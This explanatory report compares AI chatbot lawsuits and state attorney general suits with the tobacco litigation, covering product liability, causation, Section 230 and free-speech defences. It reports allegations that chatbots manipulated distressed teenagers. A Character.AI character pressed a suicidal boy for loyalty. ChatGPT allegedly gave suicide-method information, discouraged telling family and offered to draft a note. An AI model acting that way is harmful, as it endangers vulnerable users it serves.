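# Chatbot Lawsuits, State Attorneys General and the Tobacco Comparison

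## How tobacco litigation worked and why chatbot cases are compared with it

Since 2024, American families have sued the makers of AI chatbots, mainly Character.AI and OpenAI, over suicides and other psychological harm. The best-known suits concern two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers who can investigate companies and sue them on a state's behalf, have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed their own suits on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

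Many commentators compare the chatbot cases to the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, which ended in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998. Under that agreement, the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states and accept limits on their marketing.

### Who makes the comparison

Politico published the best-known version of the comparison, *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026), on June 6, 2026, five days after Florida sued. The article describes one legal strategy used against tobacco companies, then social media companies, and now AI companies. The strategy rests on product liability, the law that requires a maker or seller to pay for injuries that a defective product causes. Mak also pointed to differences, mostly in how the law treats speech.

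Two days later, The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* made the comparison more boldly. According to the article, the tobacco companies lost because they had known the risks, suppressed the evidence and sold the product as safe, and the chatbot cases have the same structure. It says "the tobacco analogy stops being a metaphor" if internal messages show that OpenAI's leaders understood the risks before launch, which had not been established in June 2026.

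Matthew Bergman has worked on both social media and chatbot suits. He represents Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and his team won a March 2026 jury verdict in Los Angeles against Meta and Google over a child's addiction to Instagram and YouTube. In an interview with Hepburn in *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, he explained his firm's legal approach. For years social media companies had relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Courts routinely threw out suits over what users had posted, so Bergman's firm sued from the outset over product design, including the recommendation algorithm, the endless scroll, and the "streaks" that reward daily use. He thinks this approach fits chatbots even better because no third party wrote the harmful words.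 He said he hopes these early suits will make AI companies change course before they get the fifteen years that, by his count, social media companies had.

Most of the people who draw the comparison have a stake in it. Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, advertises that he has recovered over a billion dollars for injured clients, and injury lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover. Lawyers quoted by the firm Labaton (2025) drew the tobacco parallel while predicting many more suits. *Big Tech Knows It's Harming Kids* (Blumenthal, 2026) uses it to promote a Senate bill on children's online safety. Blumenthal helped lead the states' tobacco suits as an attorney general. The industry's side can also use the comparison, since a company facing dozens of state suits may prefer a single federal law. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who works at a think tank whose funders include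 Anthropic and Alphabet, told Mak that the Florida suit reflects frustration at the lack of a uniform federal standard.

### Why smokers lost for forty years

Smokers began suing in 1954, soon after the first widely reported studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. By 1988 they had filed more than three hundred suits without collecting any damages, according to EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker*.

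The smokers' legal theories were credible. Some smokers alleged negligence, meaning carelessness. Others relied on strict liability, which holds a maker liable for a defect without proof that it was careless. Two of the kinds of defect that product liability recognises matter here. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, rather than an error in making one unit. A failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of.

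A later and successful suit, *Henley v. Philip Morris*, alleged both a design defect and a failure to warn. Daynard and Gottlieb reproduce the complaint in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*. It alleged that adding ammonia to tobacco delivered more nicotine and so increased the risk of addiction, which would be a design defect because it would affect every cigarette made to that recipe. The failure-to-warn allegation was that the company knew people who started young were likely to become addicted and would find it extremely hard to stop, while ordinary smokers had no way of knowing how bad the odds were.

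The companies answered with two arguments that were hard to reconcile. They denied that cigarettes had caused the plaintiff's cancer, and they said that everyone, including the plaintiff, knew smoking was dangerous. The second defence, called assumption of risk, holds that a person who understood a danger and freely chose to face it cannot blame the seller. Most courts let the companies argue this to a jury rather than dismissing the case because of it, and that was usually enough for the companies to win. The warning label on every pack, though it looks like a concession by the industry, helped them because jurors could easily conclude that a smoker had made a choice and should live with it.

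The tobacco companies also had a strategy of making suits so expensive that few smokers would start one, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a Surgeon General's report. The appendix takes this from an article that Daynard, who has spent much of his career on the plaintiffs' side, co-wrote, but the companies' conduct fits it. They fought every early case and refused to settle, as Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation* recounts. In 1988 a New Jersey jury finally awarded damages to the family of a smoker, Rose Cipollone, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family eventually gave up.

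### The states sue for their own money

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies, now with the state itself as plaintiff, for what it had spent treating smoking-related illness, much of it through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to *Tobacco* (Hering, 2018), a chapter by the chief tobacco lawyer of the National Association of Attorneys General, the state alleged that the companies had acted as a cartel, had known that nicotine was addictive, had failed to develop a safer cigarette when they could have, and had enriched themselves at the expense of Medicaid.

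Tobacco companies had defeated individual smokers' lawsuits by arguing that the smokers knew the risk and took it. That defence was weak against a state, which had not smoked but was paying smokers' hospital bills. A state could also use figures for thousands of patients, whereas a smoker had to prove what caused one tumour. The Next Web's account stresses concealed knowledge and leaves out these advantages, but the change of plaintiff probably mattered about as much as the documents did.

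Minnesota sued that August together with the state's largest private health insurer, and it added consumer fraud and antitrust claims. State consumer-protection laws let states seek penalties and court orders against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Minnesota accused the tobacco companies of deceiving consumers by promoting cigarettes while concealing that they were harmful and addictive. A deception claim depends more on what the company told its customers than on any one customer's medical history.

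The states also avoided the expense of suing by hiring private lawyers who paid for the litigation and would have absorbed the loss if it had failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. By the summer of 1997, forty states had sued.

### The documents

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In the injury suits of the 1980s, it produced about 1.7 million pages, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* by Walburn (1999), one of Minnesota's lead lawyers.

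The breakthrough came in 1994, when thousands of pages of leaked documents reached journalists and researchers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied them at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker. One line from a company executive, Addison Yeaman, in July 1963 became famous: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Three decades later, tobacco companies were still telling Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

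Papers like these weakened the argument that smokers chose to smoke, because an addict chooses less freely. In a 1980 internal document that Daynard and Gottlieb quote, Philip Morris lawyers worried that they could not defend continued smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Daynard and Gottlieb also compare two 1996 trials. The smoker won *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, in which the jury saw evidence that the company had hidden what it knew about addiction, while the company won *Rogers v. American Tobacco*, in which the jury did not see the same evidence. Daynard and Gottlieb say only that the evidence of fraud may have been decisive. The trials also had different plaintiffs and lawyers, so comparing them cannot settle the matter.

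Minnesota then obtained the rest of the documents through the courts. Its lawyers got more than 30 million pages in four years of litigation, according to Ciresi Conlin's *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*, an account by the state's own counsel. When the companies claimed that some documents were confidential legal advice, the state's lawyers argued that the privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. Two of the interim appeals went to the US Supreme Court. On May 8, 1998, after four months of trial, the companies settled for $7 billion just before the jury was due to deliberate. They said that the judge was biased and that they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). The documents still went into a public depository. Together with the national settlement later that year, the Minnesota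 deal made about 70 million pages public, according to *Open doorway to truth*, a medical-journal retrospective on the trial.

### A failed national deal and the agreement of 1998

The companies had tried to end all the litigation a year earlier. In June 1997 they and the states agreed on a plan worth $368 billion over 25 years. It needed an act of Congress because, according to Hering, the companies wanted immunity from class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct, and a $5 billion annual cap on awards to individuals in return.

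The Minnesota trial opened while Congress was considering the plan, and momentum for a national deal stopped (Collins, *Tobacco*, Minnesota Public Radio, 1998). The resulting bill, sponsored by Senator John McCain, failed. It would have raised the price to $516 billion, removed the immunity, given the Food and Drug Administration broad powers over tobacco, and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten.

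What the states negotiated next needed no vote in Congress, and it was smaller. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 states, with the District of Columbia and five territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The states gave up their claims for past and future health-care costs. In return the companies accepted obligations that Hering sets out in detail:

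- They pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes, and the states may spend the money on anything.
- They may not target young people, use cartoons, advertise on billboards or public transport, or pay to place cigarettes in films and video games.
- They had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, two of the industry's joint organisations, and publish their litigation documents on a searchable website.
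- They may not oppose state or local laws meant to keep tobacco from minors.
- They had to fund a foundation and a public education campaign against youth smoking, the latter with $1.45 billion.

Cigarette makers that stayed out of the agreement could undercut those that signed. The agreement therefore gave states a financial reason to pass a law requiring outsiders either to join or to place money in escrow for 25 years as security against a future suit. More than forty smaller companies eventually joined.

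The commonly cited value of the tobacco settlement, $206 billion over 25 years, was an initial forecast of total annual payments through 2025, according to *A Complex Achievement*. Massachusetts's official summary, *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, puts the base payments at just over $204 billion, before adjustments and reductions. By about 2018, the states had received roughly $126 billion.

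Americans smoked less after the agreement, but cigarettes hardly changed. NAAG, the attorneys general's association, reports in *The Master Settlement Agreement* that American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. NAAG helps enforce the agreement and so has reason to credit it for the decline, but taxes and smoking bans also discouraged smoking in those years. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026), the companies covered their payments by raising prices, and a cigarette made in 2026 is nearly identical to one made in 1995.

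The agreement also did not protect the companies from lawsuits by smokers. In 1999 a Florida jury found that the companies had conspired to conceal the dangers of smoking, and the state's supreme court later let individual smokers rely on that finding. About 8,000 filed suits. HHS reports that by the end of 2013 smokers had won 71 of the 105 cases that reached a verdict, after decades of winning almost nothing.

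### Four steps to test

Without the rhetoric, the comparison amounts to a prediction that chatbot litigation will go through four steps.

1. **Injury suits survive early dismissal.** A company's first move is usually a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the complaint, even if true, gives no legal ground for relief. A federal judge let Garcia's suit proceed in May 2025, as the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reported. When similar suits pile up in California, a coordinated proceeding can put them before one judge for pretrial work. Passing this step is far from winning: before the mid-1990s, the few smokers who got as far as a jury almost always lost.

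2. **Discovery shows concealed knowledge.** The tobacco papers showed that the companies knew of a specific danger and denied it in public. AI executives have warned loudly about their own technology. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to read those warnings to juries as proof that the harm was foreseeable, and expect the companies to cite the same warnings as a sign of good faith. Either way, a public warning about AI in general is not a concealed finding about, say, suicidal users. A real parallel would need internal evidence of a particular harm that the company hid or denied.

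3. **States sue together.** Against tobacco, forty states sued within about three years, enough to make a single settlement more attractive than a long run of trials. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 coordinated their work and shared lawyers, but filed separately.

4. **A settlement changes the industry.** Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, links to the new suits, shows that states can extract tobacco-style sums from a technology company. The harder test is whether a settlement would alter how a chatbot behaves with a vulnerable user. The 1998 agreement left the cigarette itself almost untouched.

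## The Garcia and Raine lawsuits and the claim that a chatbot is a defective product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024, about eight months after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. Her lawyers describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her central claim is that the company sold a defective product and that the defect killed her son, which is the kind of claim smokers made about cigarettes. A cigarette is plainly a product, but whether a chatbot is one was an open question in 2024 and largely remains so.

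### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. It was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in romantic and sexual terms, and also with one that posed as a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character he felt he had fallen in love with, and died soon afterwards.

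Nobody has proved this account in court. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set it out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), her May 21 order on the companies' motions to dismiss. At that stage, she had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked on an earlier chatbot model before leaving in 2021. Google later supplied Character.AI's computing power, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that it made a component of the app. A component supplier is liable if its part is defective, or if it played a substantial role in building the part into a product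 and doing so made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's technology and chips.

The law professor Eric Goldman worries in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for whatever they build. That may read the order too broadly, because Conway relied on allegations of an unusually close partnership.

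Garcia's other claims included negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

### Defects in the app, and ideas within it

The companies argued that Character.AI is a service and that strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove carelessness, covers only products. Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product, and the standard summary of the law they follow lists only tangible examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair.

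Other courts had refused to treat words and ideas as products, in suits over Dungeons & Dragons books and over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. But a Florida trial court had ruled in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, said the app had distracted the driver. The complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

Conway took the same approach. She held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained about the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report trouble or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She also complained about its content, namely the sexual conversations and the characters'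 remarks about suicide. Conway accepted that the conversations might have done the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

One exchange from the case illustrates Conway's distinction. Setzer wrote that he felt meaningless in a cruel world, and the character asked him to stay loyal to it and not to entertain other women's interest. A lawyer can argue that the app was defective because it never checked whether the user was an adult and had nothing to stop a romantic role-play and bring up a crisis line when a child wrote such a thing. Product liability covers that defect because it would exist whatever the character replied, and an engineer could fix it without changing the dialogue. The lawyer can instead argue that the character's plea for loyalty was manipulative and deepened the boy's attachment. That argument places the fault in the words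 themselves, as the Dungeons & Dragons claim did, so under Conway's distinction it fails as a product claim.

The age check is clearly a matter of design. A crisis cut-off is harder to place, because software can trigger it only by processing the conversation and classifying what the user means. The stuttering is harder still, because it is a design choice that exists only as words on a screen. Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical", partly because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the cut-off and the stuttering. But the missing age check is separate from anything a character wrote, and he answers that example with a constitutional argument, that no court could require the check.

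No higher court will rule on the point in this case. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, and on January 7, 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). The case lasted less than fifteen months, whereas cigarette makers refused for decades to settle with smokers.

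### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app. He died by suicide at 16. Four months later, on August 26, 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court.

The Raines' complaint, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), begins in September 2024, when Adam was using ChatGPT for homework. That autumn he told ChatGPT that he felt nothing after his grandmother and dog died, and in December he wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him. The Raines allege that over the next few months ChatGPT answered his questions about ways to die, discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning, and offered to draft a suicide note.

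They blame several features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt (sycophancy), prompts that kept conversations going, and constant availability.

California has two tests for a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The second test often depends on whether a safer design was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would help them show that a safer design was feasible. On the day they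 sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content.

In the warning claim, the Raines allege that OpenAI knew these features could endanger minors and did not tell users. They pleaded each theory twice, once as strict liability and once as negligence. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, they lose the strict-liability versions but may keep the negligence ones.

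OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require a parent's consent for anyone under 18. OpenAI presents the referrals as a working safeguard, but they could also support the Raines' case. The Raines had already alleged that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources and then continued with the subject. On that reading, the software detected danger more than 100 times and did not end the conversation.

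### Thirty-three cases before one judge

In November 2025 lawyers for other plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding covering eight ChatGPT cases, including the Raines'. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. Most of these first cases were therefore about adults, although the comparison with tobacco usually brings teenagers to mind. Some of the suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions.

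OpenAI supported the request and had an obvious reason to want one judge, since it faced the same questions in several courtrooms. The Raines opposed it, presumably because they had the oldest case and did not want to wait for the others. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By then there were twelve cases. He froze discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took charge. Each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative, because coordination is not a class action.

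Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, number 5431. In July 2026 it held about two dozen cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reported that in August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft. By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). One of the newest was filed by Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026.

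In Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' lawyers describe the coordinated cases as being about GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's conversations took place nearly two years after that model launched and may well have involved a later one. If so, a finding against GPT-4o would not decide his father's case.

OpenAI argues in San Francisco, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that it provides a service. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on this yet or set a trial date. Conway's order does not bind him, and neither do the rulings of other California trial judges, who have disagreed. In a tentative ruling in *Argast v. Uber Technologies*, McLaughlin (2023) found it enough at the outset for plaintiffs to allege that the Uber app was a product, and left the proof for later. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product-liability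 claims against the social media companies but let negligence claims continue. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google came out of that proceeding. The families suing OpenAI could therefore lose the argument over whether its chatbot is a product and still reach a jury.

### Whether the chatbot caused the death

A jury would then have to decide whether the defect caused the death. The families must show that the defect contributed substantially to the death and that no event in between broke the legal link.

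Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a break in the chain of causation because it is the person's own act. The main exception is for those who have custody of the person, such as a hospital caring for a patient. Conway found no legal authority for Garcia's argument that control over an app amounts to custody. But she still found a duty, because Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it.

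Four of the first eight California suits take a different approach, relying partly on the breach of a statute as proof of negligence. Their lawyers' petition cites the state's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide. If that law applies, the death is the harm it exists to prevent, and OpenAI could hardly argue that the suicide broke the chain of causation.

The defence is stronger when a user harms somebody else. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

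Smokers who sued faced a similar problem, because they had chosen to smoke. But they made that choice at the start, and the cancer developed without any further decision. In a suicide, the person's own act is the last step before death, which gives a chatbot maker a better argument than cigarette makers had.

The tobacco plaintiffs also had far better statistics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at 15 to 30 times a non-smoker's. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, then (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it. That share can be used as the probability that exposure caused one patient's disease. When R is 15, the probability is 93%. A civil plaintiff needs a probability above 50%, which requires an R above 2.

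There seems to be no such figure for chatbots and suicide. The best recent studies measure milder outcomes, and they do not agree:

- Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 20,800 people. Daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Even if AI caused that whole difference, the formula would give at most 23%, and some of the link probably runs the other way, because depressed people may turn to chatbots.
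- Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial by MIT and OpenAI. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but the participants chose how much to use it, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness.
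- Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with mental-health problems or at risk of them. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group than in a group on a waiting list.

The Therabot result somewhat supports the families' case because it suggests that a chatbot's effect depends on its design, but it does not show that ChatGPT's design caused anyone's death.

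In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate includes people whatever the cause of their distress, so it does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. The estimate may still make it harder for OpenAI to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable, since the company can count them, but OpenAI published it only after Adam Raine's death.

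The families have chat transcripts rather than epidemiological evidence. Smokers' lawyers had no comparable dated record of how cigarettes damaged one person's lungs. The transcripts preserve what the user wrote and what the chatbot replied, sometimes until the last minutes. They can also help the defence by showing that the user's distress had other sources. The complaint by Adam's parents describes his grief, and OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts began earlier. Neither point automatically defeats the claim, since a defect need not be the only cause, but the Raines will have to show that ChatGPT made a difference to a boy who was already at risk.

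The warning claims also require that somebody would have read the warning and acted on it. Garcia alleged that, if warned, she would have kept her son off the app. The defence objected that she had not alleged any habit of monitoring his technology or reading warnings, and Conway replied that no authority required her to allege one. Goldman asks whether Garcia would ever have seen a warning in an app that her son used and she apparently did not. One answer, from Rinkerman, is that makers of children's products sometimes have to warn parents.

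Charbel Habib told reporters that if his son had known there was a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it". That may be true, but teenagers kept smoking after every pack carried a warning. Under the Florida rules Conway applied, a warning claim fails if the plaintiff would not have read the warning or already knew the danger. Each widely reported death therefore makes the next family's warning claim a little harder to win, much as the label on the pack did for smokers' claims, though jurors may be less willing to hold a 14-year-old boy responsible for his choice than they would an adult smoker.

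## Section 230, free speech and what the companies knew

A jury will hear about causation and warnings only if the case survives a motion to dismiss. A judge who grants that motion usually ends the suit before discovery, so the family's lawyers never see the company's test results or emails. Cigarette makers' wins against smokers mostly came later, in jury trials, and even the suits smokers lost in the 1980s turned up documents. Chatbot makers have two defences that could end a case earlier. Section 230 could protect them if somebody else counts as the author of a chatbot's words, and the First Amendment could protect them if the words count as speech.

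### Who provides a chatbot's words

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A company relying on it has to establish that it provides such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information.

For Section 230 to protect a company, the company must first provide an interactive computer service, which an online chatbot almost certainly is. Second, the claim must treat the company as a publisher or speaker. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restated the usual test in a social media case, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), under which Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would require the company to monitor other people's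 content. Garcia's complaint about the missing age check probably falls outside Section 230 on this ground alone, since a company can check a user's age without reading anyone's messages. Third, the information must have come from someone else.

Under Section 230, chatbot makers have the most trouble with the question of who wrote a message. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose protection for a message it only helped write.

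The case for Section 230 protection starts with the fact that a chatbot writes only when a user prompts it and learned to write from other people's text. A company could argue that its model only "remixes" its training data, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects that argument. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell on extending Section 230 to generative AI, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). In that case, a federal court in California held that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate content. But moderating users' posts is very different from writing answers to their prompts.

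Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply to the remix argument that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and this does not excuse them from liability for defamation. The argument is especially weak when a plaintiff can show that a false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors who lost money in a stock scam sued Meta over ads on Facebook and Instagram. The scammers had allegedly used a Meta tool that generates additional text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but held that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". The same day he dismissed a companion suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread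 ads the scammers wrote. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 may cover a model that repeats its source or its user word for word, but not a model that produces something new.

On that reading, Adam Raine wrote his half of the conversation and OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's half. The case would be harder if a chatbot quoted a web page or played a character whose personality another user had written.

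Court rulings do not seem to go as far as The Next Web's article on the "Big Tobacco moment", which said that courts had already rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), by a firm that represented one of the defendants in *Garcia*, found in April that courts had generally handled chatbot cases without relying on Section 230. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* does not appear to have decided whether the defence applies. By July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), also from a defence-side firm, described courts as more reluctant to apply the law in generative AI cases, at least on a motion to dismiss. The question remains open, and the Raines' suit could produce a direct answer. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* calls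 it perhaps the most consequential question in the modern history of internet law, which is somewhat overstated.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on early appeals

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026 was about when a company can appeal. The trial judge had let most of the states' and school districts' claims over Facebook and Instagram go ahead, but held that Section 230 significantly limited them. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial.

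Federal appeals courts normally hear a case only after it has ended. A narrow exception covers orders that conclusively settle a question separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Whether later review would be enough depends on what Section 230 gives a company. If it gives immunity from suit, meaning a right to avoid litigation altogether, an appeal after trial comes too late to protect that right. If it gives only a defence to liability, a company that loses at trial can appeal and have the judgment thrown out.

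The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, and dismissed the appeals. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that when Congress wants to grant immunity from suit, it does so unequivocally. Meta pointed to the words "no cause of action may be brought" in the statute. Nguyen answered that Congress may have added them to cover suits for court orders as well as suits for damages, or to be thorough. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same result in 2016.

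Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law works because suits can be dismissed early. He argues that a website that must pay for years of litigation before it can win will take down users' posts to avoid the expense. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's warning in *Roommates.com* (2008) that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and counts more than 3,000 suits that can now proceed. He also relies on Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230 and says Congress added the disputed words precisely to block litigation.

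EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that *Roommates.com* was an en banc decision, which carries more weight than one by a three-judge panel, and that the court said there that the law protects websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability. Nguyen's opinion cites *Roommates.com* several times but does not address that passage. EFF's argument is probably the best one against the ruling, because it does not depend on which side is right about the history of 1996.

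A chatbot maker can still win dismissal under Section 230 at the start of a case. But in the federal courts of the western states, it can no longer appeal immediately as of right if the trial judge denies dismissal, and discovery can go ahead. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court, which follows its own rules on appeals, so the ruling affects them only indirectly.

### Whether the output is protected speech

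The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares. Seeborg still dismissed the case in June 2026. He reasoned that this argument made it a securities suit, which a federal statute barred the investors from bringing under state law.

Families suing chatbot makers could create a similar problem for themselves. The more firmly they insist that the company wrote the words, the more the words look like the company's own speech. The companies, however, cannot easily claim a speaker's rights while also saying that somebody else was speaking.

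Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, which let it claim First Amendment protection without saying who the speaker was. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the company's motion to dismiss, which argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech at the outset, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or murder. The company also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would make its characters less engaging for everyone. In a passage quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, it called its chatbots new but the principles requiring dismissal "long settled".

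Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. But those rights help the company only if the chatbot's output is speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it is. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, gave MLex a reason to think they are not: unlike the author of a book or song, a chatbot has no expressive intent behind its words.

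Critics attacked this part of the order hardest. Eric Goldman replied on his blog that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE urged Conway to permit an immediate appeal. It called her analysis cursory, argued that the Constitution protects expression made with AI as it protects expression made with any other tool, and warned that her ruling could stand for years before a higher court reviewed it. Calvert argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Conway was mistaken.

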